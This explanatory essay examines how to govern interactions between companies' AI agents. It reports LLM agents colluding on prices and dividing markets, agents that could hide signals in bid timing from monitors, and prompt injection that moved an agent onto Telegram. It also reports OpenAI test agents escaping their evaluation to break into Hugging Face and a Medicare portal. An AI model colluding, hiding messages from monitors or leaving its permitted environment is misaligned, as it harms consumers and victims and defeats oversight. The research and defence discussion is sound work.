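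*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports that two competing language models can reach high prices. Each model set the price for one of two firms over 300 periods. It saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and it wrote plans for itself to read in the next period. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The models could not exchange messages, and they weren't told how demand worked or that the competitor was a computer.

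The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated that the agent should protect profit, and the other said that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Prices ended above the competitive level under both versions. They were higher under the version about profit, and the two firms' combined profits came close to those of a single monopolist. A marketplace that inspects its members' instructions for signs of collusion would find nothing improper in either version.

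The models' written plans help explain the result. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether this concern raised prices, Fish and colleagues rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. The agent then set substantially higher prices. The main experiments used GPT-4, but the paper's August 2026 version reports that the findings hold with GPT-5.2.

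Agents can also divide a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce instead of what to charge. The market had several products, and the agents ended up specializing so that they competed less.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market to compare ways of preventing collusion. It ran 90 simulations under each of three arrangements, with six pairings of models. In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, their instructions banned collusion. In the third, a published rulebook listed the possible violations, the penalty for each, and how an offender could return to good standing. One program opened cases based on public market results, and another applied the listed penalties and logged every step. Neither program overrode the agents' decisions, so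 an agent could still collude and accept the penalty.

Severe collusion appeared in half the runs with no restraint and in 5.6 percent of those with enforced penalties. This drop fits the earlier results on fixed rules for single agents. The written ban produced no reliable improvement.

A real operator would have more trouble deciding what counts as evidence of collusion. In the experiment a program could treat specialization as a sign of it, but a real company may specialize because it is good at making one thing. Prices may also rise together because sellers share a cost, as when more expensive crude oil raises costs for all filling stations. The operator needs cost data to tell these cases from collusion, and sellers will be reluctant to provide it.

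Reid and colleagues therefore want the framework to require members to monitor their agents' reasoning and share the results, alongside a search for suspicious patterns across the market. The rewinding experiment gives this some support because it showed that the agents' written plans influence prices. But a plan to avoid a price war does not prove wrongdoing, since human managers think the same way. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Han and coauthors in which managers with higher cognitive skills favored keeping prices high. Agents may also stop writing such plans down if the operator punishes them for it. Reid and colleagues describe agents that could hide signals in the size or timing of their bids.

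Their preference for secret thresholds seems to conflict with a published rulebook, because penalties can deter only agents that have information about them. An operator could publish the offense and the penalty but keep secret the exact size of price movement that starts an investigation, much as a tax office does with its criteria for audits.

### Card payments, a framework that already works

Card payments already rely on a framework shared by buyers and sellers who have never met. Usually, the buyer's bank issues the card and another bank serves the merchant. The card network writes rules for the banks, and the merchant's bank puts the relevant ones in its contract with the merchant. These contracts connect a shop in Lisbon to a buyer's bank in Toronto that it has never dealt with.

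The network also lets the buyer's bank stop a payment before it goes through. The merchant's request for payment travels through its own bank and the network to the buyer's bank, which approves or declines it within seconds. If A's purchasing agent tries to pay $15,000 with a company card that has a $10,000 limit, the bank declines the payment, whatever figure the agent has in its working text. The manager has to lower the limit with the bank as well as in A's internal system, but the bank's limit applies at every merchant. This nearly links A's permission system to B's order system, but B's terms must also say that an order becomes binding only when payment goes through. Otherwise, B could still claim that A had agreed to buy, even though the bank declined the payment.

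A buyer can dispute a payment with its bank, which can reverse the charge through the same channel. The network's rules set the deadlines, the evidence required and who bears the loss. Merchants that attract too many disputes face fees and may lose the right to take cards. These are graduated sanctions of the kind Ostrom described, and they apply even to merchants that a buyer in another country could not otherwise reach.

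When an agent makes a purchase, the network has to check more than whether the card is genuine. Google developed AP2, a protocol for agent payments, with more than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal. Bansal and colleagues describe it as relying on cryptographically signed "mandates", which record what the buyer has authorized an agent to buy. Others in the transaction can check the mandate, which gives the merchant grounds to recognize the agent and to refuse any agent without a valid one. The buyer's bank can still decline the payment.

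The mandate also affects who should bear the loss in a dispute. If the agent bought something outside its mandate, whoever accepted the order could have noticed. If the agent had a valid mandate for servers under $10,000 and chose bad ones, the signed record supports the merchant's case, and the loss probably stays with A. The protocol supplies evidence for such cases, but the network needs rules for deciding them. Ordinary card disputes tend to concern stolen cards or undelivered goods, and neither category covers a poor choice by a genuine, authorized agent.

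A payment network also controls only payments, so it doesn't stop A's agent from revealing its limit during the negotiation or from repeating C's planted text to B. Many large business purchases go by invoice and bank transfer, which give A fewer ways to reverse a payment.

### The owner of the framework

In a marketplace, payment network or consortium, the operator acts as the common designer that agents from different organizations otherwise lack. It decides which channels exist, what terms mean and who may remain a member. These decisions can have large unintended effects.

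In the simulated market that Bansal and colleagues built, customers' agents looked for restaurants and building contractors, whose agents replied with offers. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received between 60 and 100 percent of the time, and almost never the third. The paper reports that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage, although the least biased case it reports, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor, works out at 4.5 times. An operator that passes on each offer as it arrives therefore gives sellers more reason to invest in speed than in lower prices. It could instead collect offers for ten minutes and deliver them together in random order, though the study did not test this.

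Longer search results also led to worse purchases. When the market showed 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. The businesses and customers were synthetic and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these effects may have changed. Ordinary decisions about how to display and order offers can matter as much as the formal rules, and that finding is more durable.

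An operator might also profit from what it is supposed to prevent. A marketplace that takes a percentage of each sale earns more when prices are high, provided customers keep buying. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Affonso on platforms and sellers that separately learn strategies exploiting the biases of shopping agents. These strategies complement each other and harm consumers, even without any agreement. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) models an extreme version of this danger in SovSim, a simulated commons in which one agent has the formal right to take everything left in the pool.

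Restricting a marketplace's operator as well as its members is a better safeguard against collusion than relying on competition. Buyers can leave a marketplace that lets sellers overcharge them, but they have to notice first, and collusion without communication is hard to see from the outside. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the enforcement program could apply only the penalties in the published rulebook, and it left a log that outsiders could audit. A marketplace could bind itself in the same way and pay someone independent to read the log. That wouldn't help if the rulebook favored the owner, so customers also need a say in writing it. A consortium run only by sellers would be the worst controller for collusion, however well it managed a shared resource.

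The owner also has no authority over what agents do outside its own channels. Reid and colleagues call it "substrate escape" when someone persuades an agent to leave the channels that the framework governs. B's agent might send A's agent a link and suggest finishing the deal there, where the framework's quotas, logs and clearance periods would not apply. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, used planted instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection and take orders from an attacker over Telegram.

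The framework can narrow this gap by requiring its members to use allowlists and to treat any address that a counterparty supplies as data. It can also suspend B for moving deals outside the framework, but it cannot do anything about a buyer that never joined.

Frameworks could also recognize one another, as national aviation authorities do. Reid and colleagues see an obstacle in the software, because the large vendors may adopt different identity standards or implement the same one differently, and no institution has clearly taken responsibility for making them work together. Until one does, Company A could belong to two marketplaces that define "authorized" differently, and its agent would have to keep track of which marketplace it was in.

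## What can be enforced when no agreement binds the agents' owners?

A marketplace can compare company A's record of an order with company B's because both agreed to share their records when they joined. In an open environment, owners don't have to share records, so a company might not learn that a stranger's agent has harmed it unless the agent's owner chooses to say so.

### Two incidents in 2026

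Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing their hacking ability and had not intended them to leave the test environment. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had detected the attack itself, concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible, and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had a log of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model was behind them.

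OpenAI didn't know either. According to OpenAI's technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool inside OpenAI flagged unusual activity, which staff did not at first connect with Hugging Face. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' role the next day.

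Hugging Face had a record of what the intruder did, and OpenAI had its agents' transcripts, so each company had only part of the evidence. But the lack of a link between the companies doesn't explain the whole delay, because OpenAI had received its own warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on June 27 that led staff to the agents' unauthorized message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue.

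The other incident took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, though it was already June 19 in Australia. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after reviewing its agents' past runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal.

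Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. The agency's staff read the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check, and took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on September 19.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
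|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | July 11–13 | June 18 |
| Affected organization finds out | By July 16, from its own monitoring | September 11, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI links the activity to its agents | July 20 | By August 12 |
| OpenAI notifies the affected organization | July 20 | September 10 |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | July 21 | September 23 |

Albanese said nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information "at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The direct harm seems to have been small. The delay is more worrying, because the agency went almost twelve weeks without knowing it had anything to investigate.

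Both incidents were favorable cases in one respect, because OpenAI is easy to find, keeps detailed records and came forward. It also let two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine the July attack. However, Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to July 13. Airlines do not normally choose the dates that an aviation accident investigation covers.

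Affected organizations can also have reasons to keep quiet. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the Medicare incident unless both agreed. Silence might have given the agency time to make repairs, but it would also have kept the warning from others with similar weaknesses.

Both incidents are good evidence about feedback in an open environment, where a company depends on its own monitoring and on the other owner's willingness to report, although neither was a negotiation between two companies' agents. Company A can improve the part it controls by watching for unusual activity and having someone read its security inbox more than once a day.

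### One actor with many identities

Hugging Face eventually found out who was responsible, but that would often have been harder on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Researchers found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other people's agents in the site's content, though this figure does not show how many agents obeyed. The site's identifiable owners had about 88 agents each on average, so blocking one account might leave its owner with dozens of others.

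This is a serious problem for reputation systems, which let strangers rate one another so that later strangers can decide whom to trust. Such a system works only if one name represents one actor, and if losing a good name hurts. Suppose a dishonest seller also has 88 agents. Each agent can praise the other 87, which gives

88 × 87 = 7,656

favorable ratings without a single sale. An honest seller with 200 satisfied customers would look less established.

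An actor can also evade per-name limits by using many identities. With a daily cap of 10 memory modules per buyer, one actor using 88 names could order 880 a day.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, such as all participants having similar computing resources.

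Making each name expensive would help. If a seller can gain $5,000 by taking a payment and disappearing, a $50 registration fee will not stop it, but a $6,000 deposit would. But someone has to hold the deposit and decide when the seller has forfeited it, and an open environment has no agreed judge. Small honest sellers might also be unable to afford the deposit. The seller's bank account is not a reliable substitute for a name, because people can create and fund cryptocurrency accounts without registration or identification, as Allen and colleagues point out.

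Company A can protect itself by counting only the ratings of companies it already knows, which excludes the 7,656 invented ratings. But A then has no ratings to use for a seller that none of those companies has used, which is when it most needs a reputation system.

### When voluntary rules hold

Reid and colleagues expect governance in open environments to be polycentric where it exists at all. The Internet already has two working examples in web certificates, which rely on a few powerful companies, and routing security, which relies on thousands of networks adopting the same check.

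A web certificate shows that a website controls the domain name in its address. A certificate authority checks this and signs the certificate. Each browser uses its own list of accepted authorities or the operating system's, and warns users about sites whose certificates come from any other source. Browser makers have no contract with website owners, but they still have a lot of influence because few owners would buy a certificate from an authority that had been removed from the browsers' lists.

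Anyone can look for certificates that a certificate authority should not have issued, because Chrome has required authorities since 2018 to record new certificates in public logs. In January 2017, before that requirement covered all authorities, a researcher used the logs to find suspicious certificates from Symantec. Google's engineers later said the problems affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec said it had wrongly issued 127.

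Google won the dispute with Symantec because it controlled which certificates Chrome trusted. Symantec accounted for more than 30 percent of valid certificates in 2015, so rejecting them all at once would have broken much of the Web. Google therefore withdrew Chrome's trust in stages, in April and October 2018, and Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, which issued replacements.

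Entrust lost its place after a long series of smaller failures. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting Entrust certificates logged after November 11, 2024, citing years of rule violations and broken promises to improve. Mozilla set a cutoff for Firefox at the end of November. Earlier certificates continued to work until they expired, which gave website owners time to find another supplier.

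Internet routing has no party comparable to a browser maker. The Internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks that announce to their neighbors which addresses they can reach, and the basic protocol does not check these announcements. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube within Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement spread, and much of the world could not reach YouTube for about two hours.

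The remedy is for the holder of a block of addresses to publish a signed record naming the network that may announce it, and for other networks to reject announcements that contradict the record. The regional organizations that allocate addresses began offering these records in 2011, but large networks were slow to act on them. AT&T started rejecting contradictory announcements from its peers in 2019. In May 2024, signed records covered more than half of the routes for the older and more widely used type of Internet address for the first time.

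The signed records protect an address holder only when other networks check them. Cloudflare, which runs a large network, estimated in December 2022 that full checking protected only about 6.5 percent of Internet users. But a false route doesn't travel far when a few large carriers reject it. Kentik, a network monitoring company, estimated in 2022 that rejection reduced the spread of false routes by half to two-thirds.

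The certificate and routing systems each enforce a narrow rule that software can check against a public record. Browsers that reject bad certificates and networks that reject false routes protect their own users and lose little. These conditions probably explain why the rules hold without a common authority. The certificate system moves faster because a few browser makers can act for most users, while networks had to be persuaded one at a time to adopt the routing rule.

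Company A could copy the routing system by publishing a notice on its website that it honors only orders that carry an approval signed with a particular key. Sellers have a selfish reason to check the notice, which is to avoid shipping goods for an order that A will dispute. A does not need B's consent to publish the notice, and the notice becomes more useful as more sellers look for it. But a court might not hold a seller to a notice the seller never read, and agents could find such notices reliably only if companies agreed on a format.

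Most misconduct by agents would be harder to check than a false route. Anyone can compare a route with the signed record, but a misleading sales pitch takes place in a private conversation and may look like an honest one. Publishing every negotiation would expose misleading pitches, but it would also reveal both companies' prices. Even routing checks verify only which network is at the end of a route, not the path to it, so a dishonest network can put the rightful owner's number at the end of a false path. Similarly, proof that an agent belongs to B does not show that the agent is telling the truth.

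Withdrawing trust from an agent could also do more damage than withdrawing it from a website's certificate. A website can replace its certificate before the old one expires, but a company that suddenly loses its agent may be left with half-completed orders. Any scheme for agents would need a way to finish or cancel work in progress.

### Who could play the browser's part for agents?

**Model providers** are in a strong position to stop an agent. Many agents run on models that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic operate on their own computers, so each step of such an agent's reasoning passes through the provider's systems. A provider can notice that a customer's agents are attacking strangers and close the account. OpenAI could also stop its own agents once it understood what had happened in July, and by July 23 it had reported shutting down all work that used the family of internal models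 involved.

But a provider may see that A's agent has accepted an offer of $15,000 without knowing that A's manager has lowered the limit. It may also misjudge what it sees. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the requests contained the attacker's commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Attackers can also run such models, and then no provider can close their accounts. Giving providers more power would also be awkward because both of the 2026 incidents began at a provider. OpenAI would sometimes have to judge its own agents, or those of its competitors.

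The closest equivalent to a browser is the **host**, the application that runs the agent. The host's maker could include a list of accepted identity issuers, program the host to refuse agents with forged or revoked credentials, and send out updates as soon as an issuer proved unreliable. This would protect the host's users, so the maker would have a commercial reason to do it.

However, a few browsers carry most web traffic, whereas many companies write their own hosts. B therefore has little to fear if one host refuses its agent and the others accept it. A host also works for its own user. A's host may protect A from B's agent, but its maker has less reason to protect B from A's agent. The rules would be more effective if the largest host makers adopted the same ones, as browser makers and certificate authorities do through a joint forum. The Agentic AI Foundation would be a natural place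 to agree on them.

**Tool registries**, which are catalogs of tools and skills for agents, could require publishers to identify themselves and could remove poisoned tools from the catalog. Removal would have limited the spread of the malicious skills that researchers have found in public collections, but it does not delete copies that users have already installed. A's host could also use C's price tool without a listing, since it needs only the tool's address.

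A registry could probably do more good as a public log that keeps a dated fingerprint of every version of a tool's description. A's host could refuse any version missing from the log. An owner who showed a clean description to reviewers and a poisoned one to selected customers would then leave evidence. The log would not reveal changes to code that runs on C's own computers.

**App stores** require developers to identify themselves and have long experience removing software. They could help control the personal agents that consumers send to a company's customer service desk, but they have little influence over A's purchasing agent, which would probably run on a server and never pass through a store. Reviewers examine an app before release, but an agent's harmful behavior may depend on a conversation months later. Apple and Google earn money from their stores and compete with some of the developers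 in them, so a removal for safety reasons could also serve their business.

Host makers seem best placed to enforce identity rules, and model providers seem best placed to stop agents in an emergency. Neither can enforce a limit on what everyone's agents do together. For example, if buyers' agents on different models order more memory modules than exist, each provider and host maker sees only its own customers' orders.

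### What governments and standards bodies have done

Most public work so far concerns identity and records. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with identity and authentication among its main research priorities, according to Anita Srinivasan's article on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* website. A NIST concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards to agents. This work could give host makers and identity issuers common rules, but NIST's standards are generally voluntary for private companies.

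The Internet Engineering Task Force, which also standardized the routing checks, has groups working on related problems. One is developing a way for automated programs to sign their web requests so that sites can verify who operates them. Another deals with identity for software that calls other software across several systems. Much of this work is in draft form, and drafts expire after six months unless someone renews or replaces them. Even a finished standard would spread only as quickly as companies chose to adopt it.

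Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It advises companies to limit what their agents can do, keep people accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. Company A could follow most of this advice alone, but because the framework is voluntary, A cannot use it to make Company B do the same.

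The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its duties fall mainly on providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed, and deployers, who use it. The most demanding duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and an ordinary purchasing agent is probably not one. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with the companies that supply their tools or components, except for some free and open-source ones. This rule assumes that providers know their suppliers in advance, but an agent may find a new tool while running, and its provider may have no agreement with that tool's supplier.

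California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies after a loss has occurred. It bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that someone else was at fault.

Australia's plans come closest to supplying the feedback that was missing in June and July. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the Medicare incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that AI companies would have to disclose cyber incidents and misaligned behavior, meaning actions their systems took against the developer's intentions. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

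A new regulator could penalize companies that failed to notify the government quickly or refused independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested making it a criminal offense for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct that its model then engages in. The government plans to introduce legislation for these proposals in 2027. The proposals target AI companies, so they might not cover Company B if it only uses another company's model in its sales agent. Reid and colleagues also identify risks that no existing organization is in a position to control, but they leave governments to decide how to respond.

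### One loss and several owners

Suppose the text planted in C's price report causes A's agent to give B a false delivery address. B ships $9,000 worth of servers to a thief, and A refuses to pay because it received nothing. The attacker has disappeared. B has, at most, a contract with A, and may not know that C exists.

Srinivasan argues that lawmakers still assume a simple chain in which one company develops an AI system, another deploys it, and a user directs it. She identifies three legal doctrines that fit several interacting agents badly:

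- **Component parts:** this doctrine determines when the maker of a part is liable for a defect in the finished product. It assumes that someone chose the parts beforehand. If A's agent found C's tool during the negotiation, a court would have to decide whether the agent's developer had "assembled" a product it never specified.
- **Respondeat superior:** an employer is liable for what its employees do within the scope of their work. Applying this to agents requires a principal who authorized the action. A authorized a purchase, but nobody at A authorized delivery to a stranger.
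- **Joint wrongdoers:** several parties can be liable for a loss they caused together. B would have to show what each company contributed, which is very difficult without a record of what passed from C to A and from A to B.

AB 316 does not resolve this. It bars A from blaming its agent's autonomy, but A can still blame C, and C can blame the intruder who planted the text or claim that A should have filtered its results.

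Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log entry whenever one agent hands work to another, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer. She also wants a standard identity for each agent and explicit rules for dividing liability.

How much B can collect from A depends on the liability rule. Suppose a court finds A 40 percent responsible and C 60 percent. If each company owes only its own share, B can collect $3,600 from A and has to pursue C for the other $5,400. If they are jointly and severally liable, B can collect the full $9,000 from A, and A has to recover the $5,400 from C. Joint and several liability seems fairer here, because A's agent brought C into the transaction and A knows where to find C. It would also give A a reason to use only tools whose owners it can identify.

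Another of Srinivasan's options is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. This could work for A's agent and C's tool, since A's agent decided to use the tool. The presumption does not settle a dispute between A and B, whose agents negotiate as equals with no coordinator. It could also place the loss on a software company that sold A the agent but had no say in which tools A allowed.

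Logs would help in all of these cases, but only if someone can obtain them. Srinivasan describes exchanges between agents as typically unlogged. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI had extensive records but took days or weeks to connect them with the harm. A logging law would therefore need to specify who must search the records and how quickly they must hand over what they find.

Even good logs and clear rules do not help against an owner whom nobody can identify, or one in a country where B cannot enforce a judgment. Any lawsuit also comes after the loss. In this case, A could have prevented the loss on its own if its permission system had rejected any delivery address not on A's own list.
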